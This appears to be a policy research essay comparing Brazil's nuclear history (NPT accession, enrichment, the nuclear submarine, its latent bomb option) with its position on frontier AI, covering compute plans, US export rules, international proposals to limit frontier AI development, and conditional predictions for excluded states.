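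Brazil voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 and signed it that September. The treaty bans the weapons for every member, including any nuclear-armed state that joins, so it has none of the NPT's inequality. The government sent it to Congress for ratification in 2018, but it made no progress under Bolsonaro, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Lula said in Hiroshima in May 2023 that he hoped to ratify it soon. That August, a committee rapporteur backed ratification, while another deputy wrote a dissenting opinion. Brazil was still not a party in late 2025. As a signatory, it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose under international law, but the treaty's detailed prohibitions do not yet bind it.

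Lula combines this disarmament policy with a demand for a stronger military. Silva and Kawaguti quote him telling army officers on 25 August 2026 that defence cannot wait until there is money left over. He shares Santos's concern with sovereignty and respect, but wants to address it with the submarine.

### What a president who wanted the bomb would face

Article 21 of the constitution has since 1988 limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, which governments have interpreted as allowing a reactor in a warship. It does not expressly ban nuclear weapons, though Brazilian news reports often say it does. A president who wanted to build a bomb openly would still almost certainly need a constitutional amendment, which takes three-fifths of each house of Congress in two rounds of voting, or 308 of 513 deputies and 49 of 81 senators. Santos said that Lula lacked the power to pass any constitutional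 amendment (Europa Press' *El ultra Renan Santos, cuarto más votado en la primera vuelta presidencial* (2026)), and a president from Santos's small party would find it even harder to pass one.

Leaving the NPT takes three months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a president cannot take the country out of a treaty without Congress's approval. To build a bomb, Brazil would also have to abandon its 1991 agreement with Argentina, which bans even "peaceful" nuclear explosives.

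A secret programme would avoid Congress, but any attempt to make weapons-grade uranium at Resende or Aramar would risk detection by the IAEA and ABACC, whose inspectors in Brazil include Argentines. Hidden plants would be harder to find because Brazil has no Additional Protocol, but they would need staff, equipment and uranium whose diversion might be noticed.

Argentina would then have to decide how to respond. It has its own enrichment technology and could restart the competition that mutual inspection was meant to prevent. The historian Carlo Patti told BBC News Brasil that Brazil has no nuclear weapon because it does not need one, and that Argentina never posed a real threat. A Brazilian bomb could create such a threat. Inspection and the absence of a rival reinforce each other, because each country can see that the other is not preparing a weapon and so neither needs one.

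The economic cost would depend on how other governments reacted. American law requires broad sanctions on a non-nuclear state that explodes a nuclear device. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan in 1998 and lifted most of them in 2001. An advocate of a Brazilian bomb could therefore argue that sanctions would be temporary, although India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT and Brazil would be breaking or abandoning it. Brazil's nuclear power stations supply only about 3 per cent of its electricity, so losing imported fuel would hurt less than losing trade and finance.

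The navy would have particular reason to object, since a weapons programme would endanger French cooperation on the submarine and the talks on safeguarding its fuel. Money would also be a problem, because a government that has struggled for decades to fund one submarine would have to pay for warheads and missiles as well. Carlos Alexandre de Souza (2026), in *Renan Santos ignora a Constituição com plano nuclear*, supports strengthening the armed forces in general but says the budget has no room for it. Souza's objections to the bomb itself are that it would violate the constitution and that the United States would never allow a military nuclear programme in Brazil.

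Finally, if Brazil built a bomb, it could no longer credibly criticise the nuclear powers or make demands of them. In its *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference of Disarmament* (2026), the Delegation of Brazil told the NPT review conference on 1 May 2026 that security could not continue to rest on a few states possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely. It asked the nuclear-weapon states for regular, comparable reports on their arsenals, and noted Brazil's work with Norway on ways to verify disarmament.

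### Where a grievance could do damage

A status grievance is most likely to weaken Brazil's attachment to its role as a critic, because that role is worth less to Brazilians if other countries don't reward good conduct. As evidence that they don't, Brazilians can point to the failed campaign for a permanent seat, the rejection of the Tehran Declaration and the privileges that nuclear-armed India has received. Alencar's example of Pakistan appeals to this grievance. In *Sete de Setembro*, an essay on a Brazilian defence site, Klomfahs (2026) also used Pakistan as a case study when calling for a debate on "nuclear independence".

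Pakistan is a poor model for a country that wants international status. It built its bomb against India, a larger neighbour with which it had fought several wars. Its weapons have not brought it a permanent Security Council seat or the exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group rules that India received. Brazil has no comparable enemy, and if it built a bomb it would probably lose respect as a law-abiding state and might not gain respect of another kind.

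Resentment over Brazil's rank could also weaken the legal barriers by persuading more legislators to support an amendment, though Kataguiri's proposal is still far from the necessary majority. It would have less effect on the damage sanctions would do or on Argentina's likely reaction, because neither depends on how Brazilians feel about their country's rank. Mutual inspection may satisfy some of the desire for recognition, since exporters accepted it as a special arrangement in 2011.

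The greater risk is a grievance combined with a threat. In the FGV experiment, a threat alone brought support for a bomb close to half. If Brazilians came to see the United States as both contemptuous and dangerous, politicians could present nuclear weapons as a matter of survival as well as pride. Santos tried this with rare earths and won few votes, but he was a minor candidate and no foreign power was threatening to seize them.

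### Does enrichment keep the option open?

The view that Brazil kept enrichment and the submarine as a hedge, in case it later wants a bomb, has a strong material basis. A reactor the size of Angra 1 uses about 15 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to around 4 per cent. In 2022 Resende could supply 70 per cent of Angra 1's needs, or about 10,500 kg. Enriching that to 90 per cent, with a residue at 0.7 per cent, would give

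10,500 × (4 − 0.7) / (90 − 0.7) ≈ 388 kg,

which contains about 349 kg of uranium-235, or enough for about fourteen bombs at the IAEA's 25 kg each. Brazil would still have to rearrange its centrifuges or build new ones, turn the uranium into metal, and design a warhead and something to carry it. *Band's Brasil pode ser tornar um país armado de bombas atômicas?* summarises the professor Dawisson Belém as saying that Brazil has the nuclear capacity but would pay a high political price for military use. Santos's estimate of more than ten years is hard to reconcile with this unless he meant a complete arsenal with missiles.

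In *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog discuss research on "latent" deterrence, the idea that a country may discourage attack simply because it could build a bomb, even if it does not intend to. Their own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries found that individuals commonly support both deterrence and disarmament. Similarly, a Brazilian official could sincerely want a world without nuclear weapons and still be glad that Brazil could build a bomb.

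Spektor doubts, with good reason, that Brazil kept these programmes as a hedge. Enrichment has a commercial use, the submarine has a naval one, and both have supporters who do not want a bomb. Brazil has also put the plants under two sets of inspectors and underfunded the submarine for years, which a government determined to shorten the path to a weapon would be unlikely to do. The best evidence for a hedge is Brazil's refusal to accept the Additional Protocol, but the navy's wish to protect its workshops explains that at least as well.

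Brazil therefore has a latent option to build nuclear weapons, whatever its reasons for building the plants, but there is no good public evidence that it is preparing to do so. Better evidence would be enrichment above 20 per cent, work on warheads, or a stock of enriched uranium far larger than its reactors need. A large stock would be hard to explain as reactor fuel while the Resende plant cannot fully supply even the Angra 1 reactor.

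## Brazil's position on frontier AI

Brazil owns plants that could produce the material for a nuclear bomb, but it has nothing comparable in AI. No Brazilian organisation has trained a frontier model, and the country has no publicly known computer that could train one in a reasonable time. Brazil has also never renounced any part of AI, so its diplomats cannot remind the great powers of a bargain, as they can in nuclear negotiations.

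Brazil has faced three obstacles to obtaining frontier AI since 2024: the expense of building it, foreign government bans on its sale, and refusals of access by companies that own the models. Brazil's shortage of money and computers has mattered most.

### Borrowed models and foreign computers

Brazilian developers have mostly adapted models that others built. Training a large language model from scratch is very expensive, but further training an existing model on Portuguese text costs far less. Researchers at Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, did this with foreign models in 2023 and needed 3 per cent or less of the computing used to train the originals. The method depends on foreign developers publishing their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. If they stopped, Brazilian companies would have to keep adapting ageing models.

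In September 2025 the government estimated that about 60 per cent of Brazil's digital workload ran on computers in other countries, and it offered tax breaks to companies that would build data centres in Brazil. A foreign company's data centre there would create some jobs and bring the machines under Brazilian law, but the company would still decide who could use them.

### A plan without its main machine

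In July 2024 the government presented a national AI plan for 2024–2028, with a budget of about R$23 billion. The largest share, almost R$14 billion, was for innovation in companies, much of it as loans. Almost R$6 billion was for computing infrastructure and research. The rest would pay for training, public services and regulation. The government wanted Portuguese-language models trained on Brazilian data and one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world.

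At the exchange rate of September 2026 the whole plan is worth about US$4.4 billion. Amazon alone expected to invest about US$200 billion in 2026, though not all of it in AI. At that rate it would spend as much as Brazil's plan in

4.4 / 200 × 365 ≈ 8 days.

The plans for the supercomputer changed in August 2026. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that the government would probably buy two machines, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later Lula announced a wider package that included one supercomputer, planned for Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east. Reports put the total at R$2.2 billion to R$2.5 billion. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026), R$1 billion was for the supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development.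 The package also includes a "Brazilian Cloud" and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. By then the target for the supercomputer had dropped from the world's top five to the top ten, judging by Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*.

By early November the government had not bought the supercomputer. The foundation running the tender first postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, pointed out that the new date fell after the presidential run-off, so a new government might have wanted to review the project. Lula's re-election, with almost 52 per cent of valid votes (Câmara dos Deputados' *Lula é reeleito presidente com quase 52% dos votos válidos*), made such a review much less likely. But on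 29 October the foundation suspended the tender again, this time without a new date.

The supercomputer could arrive in 2028, the plan's last year, or in 2029, after it ends. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, explains that bidders must get 35 working days once the foundation republishes its terms, and the winner may take up to 520 days to deliver.

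Its estimated price is R$959 million, or about US$182 million, roughly two-thirds of what the navy's nuclear programme received in 2025. Suppose that each accelerator (a chip designed for AI calculations) costs US$50,000 with its share of the cables, storage and cooling. The budget would then buy

182,000,000 / 50,000 = 3,640 accelerators.

The American company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips in a single complex in Memphis in 2025. Public rankings of supercomputers leave out most such company clusters, so Brazil could reach the top ten of a ranking and still be far behind the leaders in AI.

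The machine would not be useless for large models. In January 2025 American regulators used 10²⁶ operations of training as their threshold for the most advanced ones. If each accelerator sustained 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of that size would take

10²⁶ / (3,640 × 8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 34 million seconds,

or about 13 months. But during that time nobody else could use a computer that is supposed to serve public agencies, universities and companies across the country. Developers also run a great many experiments before they start a final training run, and these can take more computing than the run itself.

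### Does buying a computer bring autonomy?

The tender documents justify the purchase as a way to reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure. Queiroz compared the documents and doubts that the purchase would do this. The foundation originally planned to award 70 per cent of the marks for technical quality and 30 per cent for price. It then cut the share for price to 10 per cent and gave 20 per cent to domestic production. Under Brazilian rules, a supplier can earn credit for domestic production by carrying out certain manufacturing steps in the country, even if the accelerators come from a foreign company that controls their design.

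The new weights could be expensive. Suppose two bids are technically equal, and each bid's price score is the maximum score times the ratio of the lowest bid to that bid. One company bids R$959 million and gets full marks for domestic production, while the other bids R$480 million and gets none. The cheaper bid would win by 30 points to 15 under the original rule but lose by 25 to 10 under the new one.

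Before the machine is ready, the supplier must also provide computing capacity equal to at least 5 per cent of what it has offered. It may do so from a remote cloud, and the documents do not clearly require that cloud to be in Brazil. The government could therefore start its programme of technological sovereignty on a computer in another country. Brazilian scientists had a similar complaint about the ready-made Angra 1 reactor.

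Queiroz is mainly asking whether the purchase will bring autonomy. There is also a simpler economic objection, which is that Brazil could rent accelerators and adapt free models. At US$3 an hour each, renting 3,640 of them all year would cost about US$96 million, so the purchase would pay for itself in

182 / 96 ≈ 1.9 years,

ignoring electricity and staff. That is a good deal for a machine that is always busy. If researchers used it only a third of the time, and would otherwise rent only what they needed, it would take almost six years, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. The case for buying therefore depends on whether Brazil has enough trained people and worthwhile projects to fill the machine. Supporters can answer that a foreign government or company can cut off rented computing, and in June 2026 Brazilians saw how quickly access to foreign AI could disappear.

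### The chip tiers

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published rules that divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies, none of them in Latin America, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. Brazil was in the middle tier with most of the world, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 leading chips by the end of 2027, with exceptions for approved companies and for governments that made agreements with Washington.

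These tiers were the closest thing in AI to the NPT's classes of state, but they grouped countries differently. India, which has nuclear weapons, was in the middle tier with Brazil, Israel and Switzerland. A middle-tier country could also negotiate better terms, whereas no state can negotiate its way into the NPT's group of five nuclear-weapon states.

The limits never took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rules, two days before companies had to start complying. Even if it had kept them, they would hardly have limited Brazil's plan. The supercomputer's 3,640 accelerators might be newer and count as two or three of the reference chips each, or at most

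3,640 × 3 / 50,000 ≈ 22 per cent

of the national allowance. Brazil would have needed an American licence for an order that size, which could have meant delay and irritation, but it would have run out of money long before it ran out of quota.

The United States kept older controls aimed mainly at China and a few other groups of countries, and in July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. But on the day it abandoned the tiers, the Commerce Department had also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. If Brazil's partnership with Huawei includes those chips, its attempt to depend less on the United States could expose Brazilian institutions to American penalties.

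### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Brazilians, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that the American company Anthropic had launched days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not easily sort users by nationality, so it disabled the models. It called the order a misunderstanding, according to Jornal do Commercio's *EUA proíbem acesso de estrangeiros a novas IAs da Anthropic* (2026).

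The department lifted the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The episode supports an argument for technological autonomy better than it supports a grievance about status. Washington treated Brazilians the same as the British and the Japanese, so they had little reason to feel singled out. But a company that had built a service on one of these models lost access overnight, much as Brazil had lost its guaranteed supply of American reactor fuel in the 1970s. No official Brazilian protest is publicly known. Discussion in Brazil was partly commercial. In *Governo dos EUA restringe acesso a modelos avançados de IA*, an article on a website for accountants, Brunelli (2026)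 treated the order as a warning to businesses about technological dependence.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already chosen to restrict a model in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in a single pass. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reports that Anthropic gave access to 12 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other institutions, and that Japanese banks were due to follow. The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) describes those 40 as organisations that build or maintain critical software.

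Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, to avoid distorting competition. He suggested that Anthropic should not reserve it for what Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) calls a "select club" of big American corporations. Germany is an American ally, and its banks were worried about security and competition. A similar complaint from a Brazilian diplomat would therefore be weak evidence of a status grievance.

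No Brazilian request for access is publicly known, though a bank or the central bank could have asked in private. Brazil had reason to be interested, because in July 2025 thieves took hundreds of millions of reais from accounts that financial institutions held at the central bank. They got in through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller institutions to Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. But they used an employee's password, so a model that finds flaws in code might not have stopped them.

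Brazil had one route to information about what Mythos had found, through its membership of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. Retail Banker International reports that Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Brazilian officials could learn about weaknesses in the financial system from a briefing, but it would not let Brazilian banks run the model on their own software.

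### What Brazil asks for

Brazil's diplomacy on AI has focused on who makes the rules and who benefits. In September 2024 Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly that an "oligopoly of knowledge" was forming, controlled by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He wanted governments to regulate AI together, in a system where every state was represented. In the same speech he demanded reform of the Security Council.

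BRICS leaders set out a fuller programme in July 2025, in a separate statement on AI at the summit Brazil hosted in Rio de Janeiro. They asserted that every country has a right to develop and use AI, and called for easier access to critical components, fewer financial barriers to research and more open-source development. They also warned that artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI with broadly human-level abilities, could create "new forms of technological dependence" if only a few actors controlled it.

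Brazil needed China's agreement to this joint text, and China has its own frontier developers. A warning about control by a few actors is convenient for Beijing as long as most people assume those actors are American. The statement is still good evidence of Brazil's view, because Brazil chaired the summit and the text closely matches what Lula said the year before.

The next BRICS summit, in New Delhi in September 2026, continued this theme. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that the leaders stressed AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development. In May, their foreign ministers had called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible (The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*). A blunter statement from the members' science academies, published by the Indian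 academy, INSA (2026), describes AI capability as "concentrated in a few countries and firms".

Brazil and its partners want the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2025 they promised to help set up the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its international scientific panel, and the General Assembly created both that August. All member states can join the dialogue, which meets Lula's demand for a seat. But neither body can give a country chips or oblige a company to open a model, so Brazil gains little from them beyond a say in the discussions.

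The BRICS leaders also wrote that the world must avoid fragmented and duplicated governance "at all costs". By that standard, a declaration by a handful of governments or a private understanding between Washington and Beijing is a poor substitute for the UN. In practice Brazil has been more flexible. In November 2023 it attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, at Britain's invitation, and signed the declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Most UN members did not take part. A government committed to equality might still have attended, since staying away would have gained it nothing, but a government that wanted rank would certainly have gone.

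### Old arguments in a new field

Some of Brazil's AI language is close to what its diplomats have used on nuclear questions for decades.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | The NPT's "built-in asymmetry" (2015) | "consolidation of asymmetries" (Lula da Silva, 2024) |
| Right to the technology | "neither conditional nor derivative" (2026) | "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" (BRICS, 2025) |
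| Sovereignty | Additional Protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" (2026) | Governance must "respect sovereignty" (BRICS, 2025) |
| Privileged groups | "unjust and discriminatory international order" (2015) | "in the hands of a few actors" (BRICS, 2025) |

Brazil's positions on AI and nuclear technology are most alike on equal rights. In both fields, Brazil argues that a country does not need anyone's permission to develop a technology for peaceful purposes. It is also suspicious of technical requirements that could keep newcomers out. The BRICS leaders warned against using AI standards as barriers to market entry, much as Brazil's diplomats have warned about nuclear safety rules.

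Brazil's legal position is much weaker in AI than in nuclear technology. Its nuclear claims rest on the NPT, but no treaty grants a right to AI. The right that BRICS leaders assert is therefore a political claim, which American companies and governments can reject without breaking a promise to Brazil.

Brazil's requests to the leading countries also differ, since it wants the nuclear powers to dismantle their weapons but wants the leaders in AI to share what they have. The BRICS guidelines cover only non-military AI, so they leave out the uses most like nuclear weapons. The statement therefore contains no AI version of Brazil's call for disarmament and no proposal to limit who may build frontier models.

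Large parts of the AI agenda have no nuclear counterpart. The BRICS leaders want developers to pay for copyrighted work, governments to protect workers whose jobs AI changes, and training data to reflect more languages and cultures. These demands come from the way companies build and sell AI, which, unlike uranium enrichment, uses Brazilians' writing as raw material and competes with millions of them for work.

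In disputes over platform regulation, the United States has accused Brazil of imposing unfair rules on American companies, much as Brazil complains about the rules outsiders impose on it in nuclear affairs. When Lula told the UN in 2024 that some digital platforms believed they were above the law, Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked the social network X for refusing to obey its orders. Ten months later, Trump cited Brazilian rulings against American social media companies when he announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, and his administration opened a trade investigation that covered digital services and Pix.

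## What the Brazilian record predicts for states excluded from frontier AI

No treaty restricts which countries may build frontier AI, but researchers and companies have proposed rules that would. If governments adopted them, most countries would be in roughly the position Brazil was in under the NPT, subject to limits that others had written. How well Brazil's conduct predicts theirs depends on why Brazil behaved as it did, and political scientists have two general theories that might explain it.

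### Two theories of low status

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) draws on social identity theory to study China and Russia after the Cold War. This psychological theory holds that people want their own group to compare well with others. Grenpec's profile *Deborah Larson* lists three ways a group that compares badly can respond: emulation, competition and creativity. Emulation means adopting the leading group's standards in order to join it. Competition means trying to surpass that group by its own standards. Creativity means excelling on some other scale, or persuading people to admire a trait they used to look down on. Emulation makes sense when the leading group admits newcomers. If it doesn't, a state will compete when the leaders look vulnerable and turn to creativity when they don't.

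Much of Brazil's diplomacy fits what social identity theory calls creativity, which means seeking status on a new scale. Brazil could neither join the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT nor outgun them, so it argued that a country with enrichment plants and no bomb deserved special respect. In Tehran it offered that record as a qualification for mediating. The theory also helps to explain why Brazil gained so little status this way. A new scale raises a state's rank only if the leading states accept it, and Washington did not accept the one Brazil proposed.

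The theory fits almost anything. The submarine counts as emulation because the six existing producers are great powers, as competition because it is meant to keep their ships away, and as creativity because Brazil would be the first producer without nuclear weapons. The theory also suggests that a state will change strategy when its current one is blocked, but Brazil kept asking for a permanent Security Council seat after 2005 while it pursued the submarine and negotiated with Iran.

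In *Ascending Order*, Mukherjee (2022) asks why rising powers sometimes fight an order that helps them grow and sometimes support one that constrains them. His answer depends on two features of an institution, which LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023) explains. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of its leaders. The Security Council is closed in this sense, whereas the International Monetary Fund ties votes to economic weight and so has room for new leaders. Procedural fairness is how impartially the institution treats the rising state. A state that finds both will accept rules that hurt its material interests. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* compares a rising state to a successful person who makes concessions to join a powerful club and expects equal treatment in return. If the club refuses, the person may reject it or try to change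 its criteria.

Mukherjee's best evidence from Brazil comes from the early 1990s. Brazil still rejected the NPT as discriminatory, yet it accepted nearly the same duties in agreements that it had negotiated with Argentina as an equal, which gave it a standing that the NPT did not.

Mukherjee's theory has more difficulty explaining why Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, when the group of five was as closed as ever. He could reply that the stronger review process of 1995 had made the treaty fairer, one of the reasons Brazil gave. But Brazil also wanted investment, computers and an end to American suspicion, and these explain its accession at least as well. The theory also treats the state as a single actor, so it leaves out the navy, which has the most to lose from the Additional Protocol. And it does little to explain why Argentina, which has no ambition to lead, also refuses the Protocol.

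Mukherjee's theory better predicts when a state will resist, and Larson and Shevchenko's better predicts the forms its resistance may take. Neither predicts how much a government will spend to gain status, and Brazil's budgets are more informative about that.

### Proposals to limit who builds frontier AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task (Klein and Patrick 2024). Later proposals are much more specific about who would decide and who would have to obey.

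The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level that American regulators used in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

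These limits would reach countries nowhere near the frontier. At the speed assumed earlier for Brazil's planned supercomputer, it would cross the upper limit in

10²⁴ / (3,640 × 8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 343,000 seconds,

or about four days. It would cross the lower limit in under an hour.

An Executive Council would run the agreement by consensus and could amend it for everyone. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Other states in the agreement could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could invite selected states to join its debates without a vote, or admit them as full members later. States that joined the agreement would get security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and possible exemptions for work such as medical technology. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips and might face sanctions. A state could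 leave with twelve months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Any state that then tried to build superintelligence could face sabotage or military attack.

Unlike the NPT, this agreement would also bind the countries leading it, which is a concession to equality. But owners could keep using their existing models, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 trained above the limit by mid-2025. A country that had none could not train its own without an exemption. The date of the agreement would therefore divide countries much as the NPT's 1967 cut-off did, though less sharply, because anyone can run the models whose developers have published the weights.

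*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary halt as unworkable. It predicts that great powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also recommends that states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A country like Brazil, neither a rogue actor nor a superpower, could go on developing AI, but a rival that found its project too risky might sabotage it, and Brazil would struggle to threaten the same in return. The paper's conclusion mentions "negotiated benefit-sharing" if countries later develop superintelligence together under supervision, but that reward is distant, and the countries with the most chips would presumably dominate the negotiation.

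A milder plan, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require audits above a computing threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development. Probably only countries with such an institute would have a say.

In 2026 AI companies began asking for limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the two laboratories proposed the coalition to the G7 summit in June and that Canada supported it. The coalition would exclude China, according to PYMNTS. In July more than 1,200 people at AI companies asked the US government to help with a plan for slowing development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower AI development, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

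*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that neither leader was interested in a slowdown, and that in China the calls for one looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. If a country as close to the frontier as China suspects this, countries much further back probably will too. Many governments also evidently expect something in return for restraint. At the UN later that month, leaders combined calls for pacing and coordination with calls for capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure (*Statement*, Aguirre, 2026).

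OpenAI's proposal of 30 November offers little to states excluded from frontier AI. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new step. The proposal asks laboratories for a commitment, so a country without a laboratory has none to make.

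### Five conditional predictions

If limits of this kind come into force and a state outside the leading group accepts them, Brazil's record suggests that the state will do five things, each under certain conditions.

| The state will | Provided that | Brazilian episode | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the core bargain | No rival threatens it, and leaving would be expensive | The renunciation has held since 1990 | States leave soon after a snub, with no new threat |
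| Resist added inspection | It has technology of its own and a powerful institution that wants to protect it | Refusal of the Additional Protocol | Such states readily accept new inspections from which the leaders are exempt |
| Build the most advanced capability still permitted | A powerful institution at home would run the project | The nuclear-powered submarine | Such states leave permitted projects unused and rent what they need abroad |
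| Mediate uninvited | The leaders are in dispute with a government that trusts it | The Tehran Declaration | Several such disputes pass and no excluded state steps in |
| Trade compliance for exemptions | The leaders need its consent | The 2011 exception for nuclear buyers | A state that could block a rule binding on itself lets it pass for nothing |

The safest prediction is that an excluded state will keep to the core bargain even if it is discontented. Brazil's governments never tried to reverse the renunciation, despite repeated disappointments after 1990, because leaving the bargain would have done Brazil serious harm and no enemy gave them a reason to accept that harm.

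Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted the Additional Protocol, so not every state excluded from frontier AI should be expected to resist inspection as Brazil has. A government that rents its computing abroad will have little to hide and will probably accept whatever inspectors ask. Resistance is more likely where an army runs its own computing centre or a national company guards its training methods, as Brazil's navy guards its centrifuges.

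Brazil's submarine suggests that an excluded state's permitted project will have ambitious plans and too little money. In AI, the project might be a national model trained just below the limit, or a very large medical model trained under an exemption. It would have a legitimate purpose, but by keeping engineers and machines together it would also preserve much of what a country needs for a prohibited project. Scher and colleagues would let exempted runs exceed the main limit, so inspectors under their proposal should expect many of the disputes to be about exemptions.

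The prediction that excluded states will try to mediate disputes is the weakest. It is based on a few months under one president, and Brazil did not try to mediate again when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025. In any single dispute, the most likely outcome is that no excluded state offers to mediate.

Brazil and Argentina used their membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to obtain an alternative to the Additional Protocol. Three years earlier, Brazil had accepted India's exemption without getting anything comparable. The prediction therefore applies only to rules that would bind the state itself.

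Even if all five predictions came true, they would not prove that status was the cause, because secrecy can also explain resistance to inspection and cost can also explain staying in. A better test is whether a state that refuses an inspection accepts the same one after gaining an equal part in designing it. If it does, secrecy was not the main obstacle. Brazil's record is mixed. It accepted full safeguards through an agreement it had negotiated with Argentina. But it still refuses to sign an Additional Protocol, even though it has long had a regular place on the IAEA's board, which approved the model text.

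### A seat without a vote

Suppose a middle-sized democracy has a few thousand AI chips, some good laboratories and no frontier AI company, and the United States and China run an agreement like MIRI's. They offer the country the use of leading models and a consultative seat, which lets it speak but not vote.

The country first has to decide whether to sign. Suppose that access to the models is worth $3 billion a year to it, that sanctions for refusing would cost $2 billion, and that the frontier programme it would give up is worth only $0.2 billion, because it could never have paid for one. The material gain from signing is then

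3 + 2 − 0.2 = $4.8 billion a year.

The government would refuse out of pride only if it valued rank at more than that. Brazil's spending suggests a far smaller figure. The navy's nuclear programme received about US$0.27 billion in its best-funded year, and rank was only one of its purposes. If $0.27 billion is a high estimate of what this government would pay for status, it would sign.

An excluded state would probably sign even if it doubted the offer. In June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two leading models for eighteen days, and SmarterX reports that the government kept the power to withdraw them again. If the state expected access only half the time, signing would still be worth $3.3 billion a year. It would ask for a guarantee, perhaps a copy of the models on its own computers, and would accept the consultative seat while calling for a vote of its own. Its legislature might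 approve the agreement on the recorded understanding that the leaders would keep their side, as Brazil's Congress did with nuclear disarmament in 1998.

Three years later the Council asks to inspect university laboratories and a military computing centre without notice. Suppose that the disruption and lost secrets would cost $0.1 billion a year, and that refusal carries a probability *p* of losing access worth $3 billion. A government with no grievance accepts if

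3*p* > 0.1, or *p* > 3.3 per cent.

A government that would pay $0.27 billion to avoid unequal treatment accepts only if

3*p* > 0.1 + 0.27, or *p* > 12.3 per cent.

Status changes the decision only when the risk is between 3.3 and 12.3 per cent. Below that range the country refuses anyway, and above it the country gives in. Brazil's risk in refusing the Additional Protocol is probably near the bottom of the scale, since refusing has done it very little harm. The imaginary country would therefore refuse unless the Council seriously threatened its access. It would call the new inspections voluntary and might propose a regional inspectorate instead.

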